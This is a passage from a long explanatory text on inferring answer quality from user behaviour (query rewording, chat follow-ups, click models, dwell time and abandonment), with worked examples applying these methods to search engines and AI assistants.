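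Clicks after rewording can strengthen the evidence. Radlinski and Joachims had judges rank the pages that 16 people had come across while searching Google. When a searcher had clicked on nothing, reworded the query and then clicked on a result, the judges preferred that result to the top two results of the earlier query in 84.5% of comparisons. This is close to the 86.4% rate at which the judges agreed with one another. When the searcher had also clicked on something the first time, the figure was about 68%. For the shop, a customer who ignores one help page, asks again and opens another gives useful evidence about which page answers the question.

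### Struggling or exploring

People also ask a series of related questions because they are enjoying a subject. Hassan, White and colleagues (2014), in *Struggling or Exploring?*, studied 3,000 Bing sessions, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Crowd workers read the logs and judged what the user was doing. In one session, a user struggling to find a single fact asked whether H&R Block's tax software works for more than one year, and about 16 minutes later was asking whether people have to buy new tax software every year. Another user moved from career advice to articles on employment and then to "what is a resume", which the researchers give as an example of exploring. The workers classed 36% of the sessions as struggling and 63% as exploring, whether or not the user had some difficulty along the way.

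Strugglers kept returning to something close to their original query, while explorers dropped old terms and added new ones. Both groups made about the same number of queries, averaging 4.36 for strugglers and 4.50 for explorers. Explorers also clicked on more results later in the session and generally spent longer on the pages they opened.

A classifier that used these differences identified the session type correctly 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing "exploring". It reached 74% using only the first query's text and past performance, and 80% after three queries, so an operator would not have to wait for the session to end. Knowing the session type also helped to predict whether the search had succeeded. Adding the classifier's labels to an existing predictor raised its AUC from 77% to 82%, and using the crowd workers' labels instead raised it to 84%.

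Almost half of the struggling users found everything they wanted, and only a little over 15% found nothing useful, so an operator who counts every struggle as a wrong answer will overestimate the error rate. Hassan, White and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have learned how crowd workers interpret a log, which may differ from what the searchers experienced.

### Follow-up questions in conversation

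Follow-up messages are normal in a chat. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026), in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, compare two ways of using Adobe Express, a design program, in August 2026. The reformulation rate was 33.1% when people searched a gallery of templates and 44.4% when they chatted with an AI assistant. Gallery users who type again usually want different results, while chat users more often want to adjust something the assistant has made, with a request such as "make it bluer". Liang and colleagues propose counting search reformulations, which are further attempts to find something, separately from downstream corrections, which change the output but keep what the search found. Adobe's logs did not yet contain the fields needed to do this fully. Until an operator can separate the two, comparing a system's rate with its own past rate, as methods for spotting outdated answers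 do, is safer than comparing it with the rate of a different interface.

Outright repeats are rare in chats. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 language models and privately noted what they thought of the replies. Only 2.9% of their messages tried the task again or revised it, while 57.0% extended or deepened it. Consecutive messages were usually close in meaning, so a detector based on similarity of meaning would flag many satisfied users.

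Users expressed dissatisfaction 1,000 times in their private notes but only 450 times in the messages from the same conversations. They mostly kept building on a reply, whatever they thought of it. The participants were paid volunteers with ten minutes per task, and people with more at stake might insist on a better answer. Even so, an operator who counts only repeated questions in a chat should expect a low reaction rate.

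Treating every follow-up message as a sign of failure would catch more failures but also raise many false alarms. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) asked students to submit ChatGPT conversations and report how they had gone. Of the conversations with follow-ups, 30.0% had failed, compared with 12.0% of those with a single question. Based on the published totals, about 80% of the failed conversations contained a follow-up, but so did about 56% of the successful ones. The sample was small (194 conversations from 25 students), and the students chose what to submit.

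In two of their cases, the students noticed errors but carried on. One student rated a conversation four out of five after 16 follow-ups, while noting that about a tenth of it was inaccurate. Nothing in the transcript marked the conversation as a failure. Another student received section numbers from an older edition of a document and worked around them.

The type of follow-up is more informative than the number. In *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied Cue:, a conversational search engine from the South Korean company Naver. They classified follow-ups by seven motives for continuing and eleven kinds of action, using GPT-4 to label 2,061 exchanges from the live service. Trained evaluators had rated each reply for overall satisfaction and for qualities such as informativeness and factual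 correctness.

Replies scored lower when the user's next message restated the question, swapped one condition for another or excluded something. Replies followed by requests for more information did not score lower, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these users were broadly satisfied but wanted a fuller answer. When qualities were rated separately, replies that made users restate their question tended to be rated uninformative, whereas replies that users directly praised, complained about or commented on tended to score low on trustworthiness. This suggests that rewording is mainly a sign of missing information, and that an operator looking for false statements should pay more attention to what users write about the answer itself.

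Two features of the study limit this conclusion. GPT-4 chose the same category as the researchers only 71% to 74% of the time. The researchers also excluded exchanges in which the search engine failed completely, so the results do not show how people respond to the worst replies.

Some messages are ambiguous even to a careful reader. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then for "20 more make them creative", and then for "20 more". The paper classifies the last message as a repeated attempt, but the user may have liked the list and wanted a longer one.

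One way to handle such doubts is to give weak signals less weight. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that looks for failures in conversations with AI agents. The system gives a thumbs-down a weight of 1.0 and implicit signals, including rewording, a weight of 0.8 or 0.5 depending on their strength. It multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and investigates a session if the highest result reaches 0.7. Because it uses the highest result instead of the sum, no number of signals with a weight of 0.5 can trigger an investigation.

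### Learning from successful rewordings

When one user rewords a request successfully, the new wording may help others who make the same request. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon used this idea to correct requests to its voice assistant Alexa. Sometimes the speech recogniser transcribes "play imagine dragons", a request for a band, as "play maj and dragons", and Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, and others repeat the request more clearly. If enough of them succeed, Alexa can replace the misheard request with the correct one the next time, without asking.

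The method learns these substitutions from three months of logs from millions of customers:

1. Cut the logs into sessions, with a new session whenever more than 45 seconds pass between requests.
2. Replace each request with Alexa's interpretation of it. "Play despicable me" becomes an instruction to play music with the album name "despicable me", so that different wordings with the same interpretation count together.
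3. Add an ending to each session. The ending is "failure" if the customer finally cut Alexa off, for instance with "stop", or if Alexa could not handle the last request. Otherwise it is "success".
4. Count how often each interpretation leads directly to each other interpretation and to each ending, and turn the counts into probabilities.
5. For each interpretation, find the one through which customers who start there most often reach success. If it is a different one, use it as the replacement.

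Steps 1 to 4 produce a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Success and failure are absorbing states, meaning that a path ends when it reaches either one.

For step 5, let Q be the table, or matrix, of probabilities of moving from one interpretation to another. Multiplying Q by itself gives the probabilities of getting from one to another in exactly two steps, and Qⁿ gives them for n steps. Adding up all possible numbers of steps, including zero, gives:

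N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents taking no steps. The entry N(a, b) is the average number of times that customers who start with request a will make request b. Multiplying it by the probability that b leads straight to success gives the score:

score of b, starting from a = N(a, b) × probability that b succeeds

This is the share of customers starting with a who end in success with b as their last request.

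Suppose that half of the customers whose request comes out as "maj and dragons" go on to "imagine dragons", and the other half give up. "Imagine dragons" succeeds 90% of the time. The only non-zero entry in Q is 0.5. Since nobody goes on to a third request, Q² is zero and N is simply I + Q:

| Starting from "maj and dragons" | N | Succeeds directly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "maj and dragons" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
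| Replace with "imagine dragons" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The replacement scores 0.45, compared with 0 for the original request. Its score is well below the 90% success rate because it also reflects how few customers got that far. When a customer starts with "imagine dragons", that request already scores 0.9, so the system doesn't change it.

Repeated requests require the full formula. Suppose that each time "maj and dragons" fails, 20% of customers try it again, 40% switch to "imagine dragons" and 40% give up. Customers then make the misheard request 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times on average. The entry for "imagine dragons" is 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, so its score is still 0.45.

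The full matrix covers about a million interpretations, so it is too large to invert in practice. For each starting point, Amazon's system follows paths of up to five steps and solves a small matrix. Paths were typically no longer than this for about 97% of starting points.

Annotators checked 5,679 of the resulting rewrites and found 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests was 55.2% accurate on the same requests. The method corrected some of Alexa's mistakes and some of the users' own, such as a wrong radio frequency. It also made mistakes, such as changing "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs". When a request fails, customers try many alternatives and often settle for something generic, which then gets a high score.

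In a live A/B test lasting more than two weeks, the rewrites reduced the rate of defective interactions by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, Amazon compared each rewrite with leaving the request unchanged. For every rewrite that made the experience significantly worse, 11.8 made it significantly better. Each rewrite counts once in this ratio, however many customers it affects.

These results cover requests such as playing a song, where customers can hear at once that something is wrong. Errors in factual answers are harder to detect, because the method defines success as the absence of failure. If someone asks how long they have to return a pair of shoes, hears "30 days" and says nothing more, the session counts as a success even if the answer is wrong.

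The method could even spread such an error. Suppose customers ask the shop's assistant whether they can still return shoes they bought on sale, and it replies that it doesn't know. They then ask about the returns period, are told "30 days" and leave. The method would learn to replace the first question with the second, so later customers would get the wrong answer instead of an honest "I don't know".

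As a safeguard, Amazon compares how often a rewrite and the original request lead to friction, meaning a frustrating or failed exchange, and removes rewrites that do significantly worse. A separately trained machine-learning model detects friction from the customer's words and Alexa's reply. Ponnusamy and colleagues leave out the details of that model, so it is hard to judge how well the filter works. If a customer accepted a confident wrong answer, such a model would have little evidence of a problem.

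Rewrites can also become outdated. The method turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for "carter four", an earlier album. The researchers suggest that the logs may cover a period when the original request usually failed and customers asked for something similar instead. Amazon therefore recalculates the rewrites every day and uses the most recent one when they conflict. However, a rewrite already in use changes the behaviour the system learns from.

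## How click models separate position from quality

Whether people click on a search result depends on its position on the page and its appearance, as well as on how well it answers their question. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) gives an extreme example from the British logs of a commercial search engine. When people searched for the social network "myspace", 97% of them clicked on www.myspace.com if it was the first result, and 11% if it was the second. An analyst using click rates to judge quality would have rated the same page excellent or poor depending on its position.

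Researchers call this effect position bias, and it varies with page layout. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) summarises eye-tracking studies. In an ordinary list of results, people's gaze follows a rough F shape that favours the top, while in image search it favours the middle. According to *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026), even a perfectly rational user would respond to a result's position.

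A click model is a probability model of which results a user looks at, clicks and is satisfied by. Analysts fit it to the logs to estimate how good each result is after allowing for its position.

### The position-based model

The simplest click model assumes that users click on a result if they look at it and find it attractive. Attractiveness here refers to the title and summary, because users can't see the page itself until they click. The chance that they look depends only on the position, and the attractiveness depends only on the result:

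probability of a click = probability of being seen × attractiveness

Suppose 90% of all users look at the first result and 27% of all users click on it. Its attractiveness is 0.27 / 0.9, or 0.3. If 30% look at the fifth result and 12% click on it, its attractiveness is 0.12 / 0.3, or 0.4. The fifth result appeals to a larger share of the people who see it, even though the first gets more than twice as many clicks.

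The logs record clicks but not what users look at, so the analyst has to estimate the 90% and 30% viewing rates. One shortcut is to use the average click rate at each position. Chapelle and Zhang found that this exaggerates the effect of position, because search engines put better results higher up, so part of the fall in clicks is due to lower quality.

Comparing the same result at different positions is safer. If 27% of users click on a page when it is first and 9% when it is fifth, people look at the fifth position a third as often as the first. Search engines produce many such comparisons by accident, because they constantly adjust and test their rankings. The comparisons only give ratios, so the analyst has to assume a viewing rate for one position, for example that everyone looks at the first result. That assumption would change the two attractiveness values in the example from 0.3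 and 0.4 to 0.27 and 0.36, but the lower result would still be a third more attractive.

With many results and positions, a program estimates all the values together. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *CLAX*, set out the usual method, which is the same kind of alternation that Dawid and Skene used for patient records:

1. Guess how often people look at each position and how attractive each result is.
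2. Count every click as a sign that the user looked and was attracted. For every result that a user did not click, use the guesses to work out the probability that the user looked at it, and the probability that they would have found it attractive.
3. Average the first set of probabilities over each position, and the second over each result, to get new estimates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

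If v is the probability of being seen and a is the attractiveness, the first calculation in step 2 is:

probability that the user saw a result they did not click = v·(1 − a) / (1 − v·a)

Suppose the search engine shows the fifth result 1,000 times, with v at 0.3 and a at 0.4, and users click it 120 times. Of the 880 users who didn't click, the model estimates that 180 looked and were not attracted, 280 didn't look but would have been attracted, and 420 neither looked nor would have been attracted. Adding the 120 who clicked gives 300 users who looked and 400 who found the result attractive or would have if they had looked. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.3 and 0.4 again, so the estimates of v and a have settled.

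The estimates could equally have been 60% and 20%, which also multiply to 12%. Only data from other positions can show which pair is right. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke explain in *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) that, in a closely related model, infinitely many combinations fit the clicks equally well if each result only ever appears at one position. To rule out the others, it is enough for one result to appear both first and second, another both second and third, and so on down the page. Similar results at different positions can also work if the model describes results by their features, but the estimates can be biased if the search engine ranks by something the model leaves out. The researchers recommend randomising some of the order where possible.

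### The cascade model

A position-based model cannot explain the "myspace" figures. On average, a result got about twice as many clicks in first place as in second, so one of the position models that Chapelle and Zhang tested predicted a click rate of 21% for www.myspace.com in first place. The actual rate was 97%. Its click rate in second place was low because the result above it was uk.myspace.com. Most British users wanted that result, and few of them looked further.

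The cascade model takes the neighbouring results into account. It assumes that users read from the top, click on the first result that looks relevant and then stop. To click on result i, a user must have passed over all the results above it:

probability of a click on result i = aᵢ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Under the cascade model, a second result with an attractiveness of 0.4 gets clicks from 28% of users if the first result has an attractiveness of 0.3, but from only 2% if the first has 0.95. In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine to see how clicks changed. The cascade model best explained clicks in the top few positions, while a model in which attention simply declines down the page fit poorly. The cascade model's main weakness is that it allows only one click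 per search, so it cannot describe someone who opens three pages in a row.

### Attraction before the click and satisfaction after it

Chapelle and Zhang's own model, the dynamic Bayesian network, keeps the reading order of the cascade model but lets users continue after a click. Each result has two values. Its attractiveness, a, is the probability that a user who looks at it will click, and its satisfaction, s, is the probability that a user who clicks will be satisfied with the page. Satisfied users stop. The others go on to the next result with probability γ (gamma), which measures their persistence, and otherwise give up. This gives three formulas:

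probability of a click on result i = probability of seeing result i × aᵢ

probability of seeing the next result = probability of seeing result i × γ × (1 − aᵢ·sᵢ)

quality of result i = aᵢ·sᵢ

A result's quality is the share of people who end up satisfied by it, out of those who look at it. Of the γ values Chapelle and Zhang tried, 0.9 gave the best predictions, which suggests users are persistent. Fitting this version requires a more elaborate form of the four-step method above.

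Setting γ to 1 made the predictions only slightly worse and the calculation much easier. Users then never give up early, so the last click must have satisfied them, and they must have seen everything above it. The analyst only has to count:

a = clicks on the result / searches in which it stood at or above the last click

s = searches in which it received the last click / searches in which it received any click

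Suppose the shop's help centre has a search box, and the logs contain 1,000 searches for "return shoes" in which the user clicked at least one result. The top two results are a general page called "Easy returns" and a page on the returns period.

| | "Easy returns" (first) | "Returns period" (second) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which users saw it | 1,000 | 850 |
| Clicks | 600 | 510 |
| Last clicks | 150 | 408 |
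| Attractiveness | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfaction | 25% | 80% |
| Quality | 15% | 48% |

The general page gets more clicks, but three-quarters of the customers who open it then open something else. The page on the returns period scores over three times as high on this measure. It would score just as high if it still gave the old 30-day period, because the score reflects satisfaction, not correctness.

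Chapelle and Zhang tested their dynamic Bayesian network by hiding the searches in which a page had come first, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the page's click rate in first place. On 58 million British sessions, its predictions were more accurate than those of the position-based and cascade models.

The researchers also compared the model's quality scores with the verdicts of human editors. The two differed on which page was better in 20% of pairs. On a search for "travel insurance", users tended to choose well-known insurers over small specialists that matched the query more closely. They were choosing a name they trusted before they had read the page. On a search for "adobe", most users clicked the link for Acrobat Reader, while the editors preferred the company's home page. The users may have had the better judgement in that case.

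Satisfaction was harder to estimate than attractiveness. Ranking pages by attractiveness alone was 0.5% worse than ranking them by quality, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to a statistically significant 1.2% when the model also included clicks elsewhere on the page, such as on the "next" button. Without those clicks, the model counted people who went to the next page of results as satisfied with the last result they opened. An operator looking for wrong answers needs the satisfaction estimate more than the attractiveness estimate, and the satisfaction estimate will be too high if the log doesn't record where users went next.

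A model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about what caused them. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and Moro, 2026) compared several models with eye-tracking data from pages of swipeable rows, like those of Netflix, and found that a close fit to the clicks did not guarantee accurate estimates of where people looked. *CLAX*, by Hager and colleagues, used data from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found that the models that best predicted clicks were not necessarily the ones whose rankings best matched those of human experts. *Advancing Neural Click Models for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Hager, 2026) also reports that methods for removing biases such as position bias brought little or no improvement on the Baidu data. An operator should therefore give more weight to how a click model performs on an audit sample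 than to how well it fits the log.

### Time spent on the page

Another clue to satisfaction is dwell time, the time a user spends on a page after clicking. A click is usually counted as satisfied if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction* (Kim, Hassan and colleagues, 2014) gives two cases where this test fails. Someone who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page that annotators judged unsatisfying. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds. In an example from *Modeling Action-level Satisfaction for Search Task Satisfaction Prediction* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2014), a user who wanted to know which metals float on water spent only 15 seconds on the page with the correct answer.

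Kim, Hassan and colleagues took 91,000 clicks from a search engine's logs, treated a click as unsatisfying if the user then reworded the query, and compared how long satisfied and dissatisfied users stayed on different kinds of page. Satisfaction became the more likely explanation after about 160 seconds on easy pages, about 175 on moderately difficult pages and more than 200 on difficult ones. The threshold was about 210 seconds for pages about computer companies when people were looking for technical help, and much lower for shopping pages.

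These figures would be too high as cut-offs for ordinary traffic. The researchers chose equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, but annotators judged 82.8% of clicks satisfying in a random sample from the same search engine. When most users are satisfied, a much shorter visit is enough to make satisfaction more likely than dissatisfaction. The order of the thresholds is more useful than their exact values, though it also relies on query rewording as a substitute for users' own opinions.

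For a stricter test, the researchers used 3,204 clicks that annotators had labelled, half of them satisfying. Dwell time alone classified 56.8% of the clicks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that ignored dwell time and used only the type of query, the topic and difficulty of the page and similar features reached 73.7%. Adding raw dwell time made no significant difference. Accuracy rose to about 81% when the model also used the typical dwell times of satisfied and dissatisfied users on that kind of page. Some of these extra features do not depend on how long the user stayed, so part of the gain may come from a better description of the page.

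### Applying click models to AI answers

Click models are easiest to apply to AI systems that show several items at once. Suppose a chatbot offers two drafts side by side, and users open the same draft 40% of the time when it is on the left and 20% when it is on the right. Being on the left doubles the open rate, so a draft that 30% of users open on the right is more attractive than one that 50% open on the left. The operator has to measure these ratios for its own layout, because people don't read a pair of drafts the way they read a list, from top to bottom.

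The same approach works for the sources listed beside an AI answer, but people rarely click on them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary, and they clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on ordinary results in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. At a rate of 1%, an answer that 1,000 people read would receive about ten clicks, spread over all its sources. The layout also differs between devices. A computer showed up to three sources beside the summary, while a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more".

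Even when there are enough clicks, they are harder to interpret than clicks on search results. A user may open a source because they doubt the answer, or because it did not cover their case, as in Shou and colleagues' body-temperature example. The source may also have little to do with the answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that an AI system can draw little from one page it cites while taking definitions and numbers from another. Frequent clicks on a source are therefore poor evidence that the sentence next to it is right.

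Click models can't separate position from quality for a single generated answer, because there is no second position to compare it with. If 12% of users click on a link in the answer, 30% could have noticed it and 40% of those found it attractive, or 60% could have noticed it and 20% of those found it attractive. A search engine could get around this by randomly placing the answer above the other results for some users and below them for others. This would measure how attractive the link is, but not whether the answer is true.

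In a chat, nearly all users see the reply, so position hardly matters and the main unknown is whether the reply satisfied them. The dynamic Bayesian network model treats continuing as a sign of dissatisfaction, but chat users often continue because they liked the reply. The model also assumes that users can't be satisfied without clicking, which is wrong for an answer they can read directly in the chat.

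Recent work on generative search has used click models for other purposes. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Baidu that predicts which suggested next questions users will click on, and uses the predictions to train a model that writes better suggestions. The researchers judged the system by clicks, relevance and variety. No one appears to have tested whether a click model for generative search can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

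Click models can still help to estimate how many people an error reaches. In *The Anatomy of Relevance*, Chuklin and de Rijke (2015) propose measuring how useful a results page is to people who read it without clicking. Human raters score the usefulness of each summary, and the analyst multiplies each score by the probability that users see the summary and adds the results. An operator could do the same with correctness. If a click model estimates that 90%, 50% and 30% of customers see three answers on a help page, and an audit finds that only the third is wrong, then an estimated 30% of customers have seen a wrong answer. The operator still needs the audit to know which answer is wrong.

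## Leaving without a click when the answer is on the page

Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate at the top of the results page and leave, while someone who searches for "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" may find no fare there and give up. Both visits look the same in the log, with no click and no further query. Researchers call this abandonment, and for years they generally counted it as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for the first case, in which the results page gives users what they need.

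The three researchers, who worked at Google, sampled queries from its 2008 logs where the user neither clicked nor searched again for 24 hours. They read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. In the United States, they judged yes or maybe for 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on computers. The shares were lower in China (49.8% and 23.3%) and Japan (32.3% and 19.0%), but the share was higher on phones in all three countries. Web pages opened slowly on phones then, so people had good reason to search for things the results page could show, such as a shop's telephone number.

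These figures are meant as upper limits. The researchers checked the pages Google returned and found that the answer was clearly or possibly there for an average of 70% of the answerable phone queries and 56% of those from computers. They also had to guess what people wanted. One of the researchers, watching a basketball game, had searched on his phone for "iupui", the abbreviation of a university that was playing. The team would have classed this as a search for the university's website, which requires a click, but he only wanted to know the university's name and left once he had seen it. More recently, about half of the abandoned queries in a labelled sample from Microsoft's Bing had succeeded.

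Individual search results show the same split. In *Why Don't You Click*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) showed 18 students one result at a time, using searches chosen because they seemed to need few clicks. The students left about 86% of the results unclicked. They rated 46.8% of these "not useful at all" and about 24% "very useful", the next largest group. Unclicked results were therefore more likely to be rated at either end of the scale than in between.

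### Reading time and gestures on phones

To tell the two kinds of abandonment apart, an operator needs evidence of what people did on the page. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, used the part of the page visible on a phone's screen. A phone doesn't record where its owner is looking, but the search app can log what is on the screen and for how long. The researchers estimated the reading time of an answer by adding up, over all the views of the page as the user scrolled:

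reading time = seconds in this view × share of the visible screen that the answer fills

If an answer fills half the screen for ten seconds and a quarter of it for another four, its reading time is 5 + 1 = 6 seconds. Large answers have longer reading times because they take up more of the screen, so the researchers also divided reading time by the answer's visible area. They also counted swipes and measured how far and how fast people scrolled.

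Sixty people used the system for five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding the latest score of their favourite team, and rated their satisfaction with each task. If a person was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled its last query a success and the earlier ones failures. Otherwise, they labelled every query in the task a failure. The resulting data had 461 queries without a click, 148 of them labelled successes. Abandonment is broader here than in the Google study because it includes queries that the user followed with another query.

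| Method | Accuracy | Bad abandonments caught | Good ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every abandonment as bad | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Count it as bad only if the user reworded the query | 61% | 46% | 7% |
| Classifier using gestures and reading time | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Classifier using the query and session | 73% | 71% | 23% |
| Classifier using both | 75% | 74% | 22% |

The combined classifier is 75% accurate, only seven points better than calling every abandonment bad. But that rule can't distinguish good abandonments from bad ones, while the classifier flags as bad 74% of the bad ones and 22% of the good ones. That difference is large enough to estimate how many abandonments are bad, provided both rates stay stable.

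The labelling somewhat favoured the session-based classifier, because any query followed by another counted as a failure by definition, and the classifier used information about whether the user had reworded the query and where it came in the session. The gesture-based classifier did not have this advantage, so its 70% is in some ways the more convincing result. In a second test, crowd workers judged 3,489 abandoned queries from the logs of a digital assistant. Classifiers using gestures or session data alone each reached 64% accuracy, and combining the two reached 68%, compared with 55% for labelling every query bad. The workers found the task hard too, and the first two to judge a query agreed only 73% of the time.

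Satisfied users tended to spend more time on the answer relative to its size. Dissatisfied users swiped more and brought more of the ordinary results into view, presumably because they were still looking. Each of these relationships was weak on its own, and total time on the page was not significantly related to satisfaction.

Computers provide fewer behavioural signals than phones. In *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements*, Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva (2020) tried to identify good abandonment from mouse movements. They counted an abandonment as good if the person had noticed an information box on the page and found it useful. Their best model had an AUC of 63%, on a sample of only 107 abandoned queries. As on phones, people spent about the same time on the page whether or not the abandonment was good.

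### What 50 visits to the same answer reveal

A single visit gives little evidence, but an operator can combine many visits to the same answer. Shou and colleagues did this for answer boxes, the passages that a search engine copies from a web page and places above its results. Each of their 18,000 question-passage pairs had appeared about 50 times in six months of logs. For each pair, they calculated averages such as the share of visits with no click and the time people spent on the results page. They then compared these averages with the crowd workers' verdicts on whether the passage answered the question.

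Clicks on a passage's source predicted its relevance poorly (AUC 58%) because people could read the answer without clicking. More than two-thirds of the relevant passages received no clicks in roughly 50 appearances each. When people did click, the passage was often only partly relevant and they wanted to know more. No matter how high the researchers set the minimum click rate, fewer than 77% of the passages that met it were relevant. Counting only clicks followed by at least 5, 15 or 25 seconds on the source page lowered the AUC slightly.

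The model that combined all 14 measures, with its AUC of 74%, classified 68% of the passages correctly. The researchers also trained a simpler model, a decision tree, whose rules are easier to understand:

| Pattern across visits | Likely verdict | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long stays on the results page, mostly without a click | Good passage | People read the answer and left |
| Few clicks on the passage's source, many on other results | Poor passage | People looked for the answer elsewhere |
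| Long stays, with many visits in which people clicked only the source | Good passage | The box was too small for the full answer |
| Few clicks on any result, many on related searches | Poor passage | People revised their question |

The first and last patterns both involve few clicks on results but support opposite conclusions. An operator who records only whether people clicked on a result could not tell them apart.

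The two most important measures in the combined model were the time spent on the results page and the share of visits in which people clicked only on other results. The importance of time seems to conflict with the findings of Williams and colleagues and Brückner and colleagues, but they were trying to classify single visits. One person may linger to read and another because the phone rang, and averaging 50 visits removes much of this noise. The model could also consider time together with clicks, as the rules in the table do.

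Reformulation had little importance in the model, although it was the best single signal in *Beyond Clicks*. That paper tested only queries that users had followed with another query, whereas many people who read an answer box do not search again. Reformulation may still be useful for judging answer boxes, because a measure can have low importance in this type of model when other measures, such as clicks on related searches, already supply the same information.

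The search engine showed a prompt asking whether the answer was helpful, but people responded in fewer than 0.001% of cases, with about 17 negative votes for every positive one. At that rate, the 18,000 passages, which appeared some 900,000 times in total, would have received fewer than nine votes. Behaviour was a much richer source of feedback, even though the model was wrong about almost a third of the passages. Shou and colleagues used the model's predictions on four million pairs to train a passage-selection system, then refined it with 5,000 human labels. The system performed slightly better than one trained on 30,000 human labels alone.

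The method needs steady traffic to the same answer. The researchers left out very popular questions, which tend to be short and easy, and their sample could not include questions that only a few people had asked. The crowd workers judged whether a passage answered the question, which is easier than checking whether the passage was true.

### AI summaries and the loss of clicks

AI-written summaries answer more questions on the results page than the old boxes did, so even fewer people need to click. Besides the 1% click rate on cited sources, Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to Google pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after they accounted for query wording and each person's habits. It was smaller for queries phrased as questions, which were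 more likely to end a session even without an AI summary.

A session counted as ended when the user left the web browser for at least five seconds. That would include people who had what they needed, people who gave up and people who phoned a shop to ask directly. Judging by the published percentages, about two-thirds of visits to either kind of page led instead to another Google search or to a site that was not among the links the researchers had recorded.

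The Pew data can't show whether the summaries caused the difference, because Google chooses which queries get one. To test this, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks and randomly assigned some of them a version that hid the summaries. For queries that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. Searches without any click were a third more likely when the summary was visible. In a survey at the end, however, the two groups gave similar ratings for ease of finding information and quality of results.

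A single survey after two weeks would miss many small annoyances, and all the participants used desktop computers. Even so, the experiment shows that the share of searches without a click can rise by a third with no noticeable change in users' satisfaction. An operator would have measured a sharp decline in quality if they counted abandonment as failure, or a large improvement if they counted it as success.

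The loss of clicks also makes any earlier calibration inaccurate. Suppose 10% of a search engine's short answers are wrong, and the operator uses clicks on other results as its signal. People click on another result after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, so the signal rate is 12%. The operator then replaces the short answers with fuller AI summaries that are wrong just as often, and clicks fall by 38% after both right and wrong answers. The signal rate drops to 7.4%. With the old calibration, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an impossible error rate of (7.4% − 10%) / (30% − 10%), or about −13%.

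Recalibrating would bring the estimate back to 10%, but the estimate would be less stable than before because the gap between the reaction rate and the false-alarm rate would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to about 12.

Clicks on cited sources are now too rare for the method used on answer boxes. If 1% of visits lead to such a click, an answer shown 50 times has a 60% chance of receiving none, whatever its quality. Clicks on ordinary results are more common, at 8% of visits in the Pew data, or about four in 50. They were also among the most informative measures in the answer-box study. But the text of an AI summary can change from one visit to the next, so the operator would have to make sure all 50 people had read the same answer.

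### Interpreting each action in context

On a page with an AI summary, a click on a result can count for or against the summary. Someone who clicks and reads for a long time probably found that result useful, but it may have supplied what the summary lacked, or the summary may have made them curious about something new. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine whose users had rated the AI summary from one to five. A traditional rule based on clicks and reworded searches had a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. A rule based on reading times reached 0.29.

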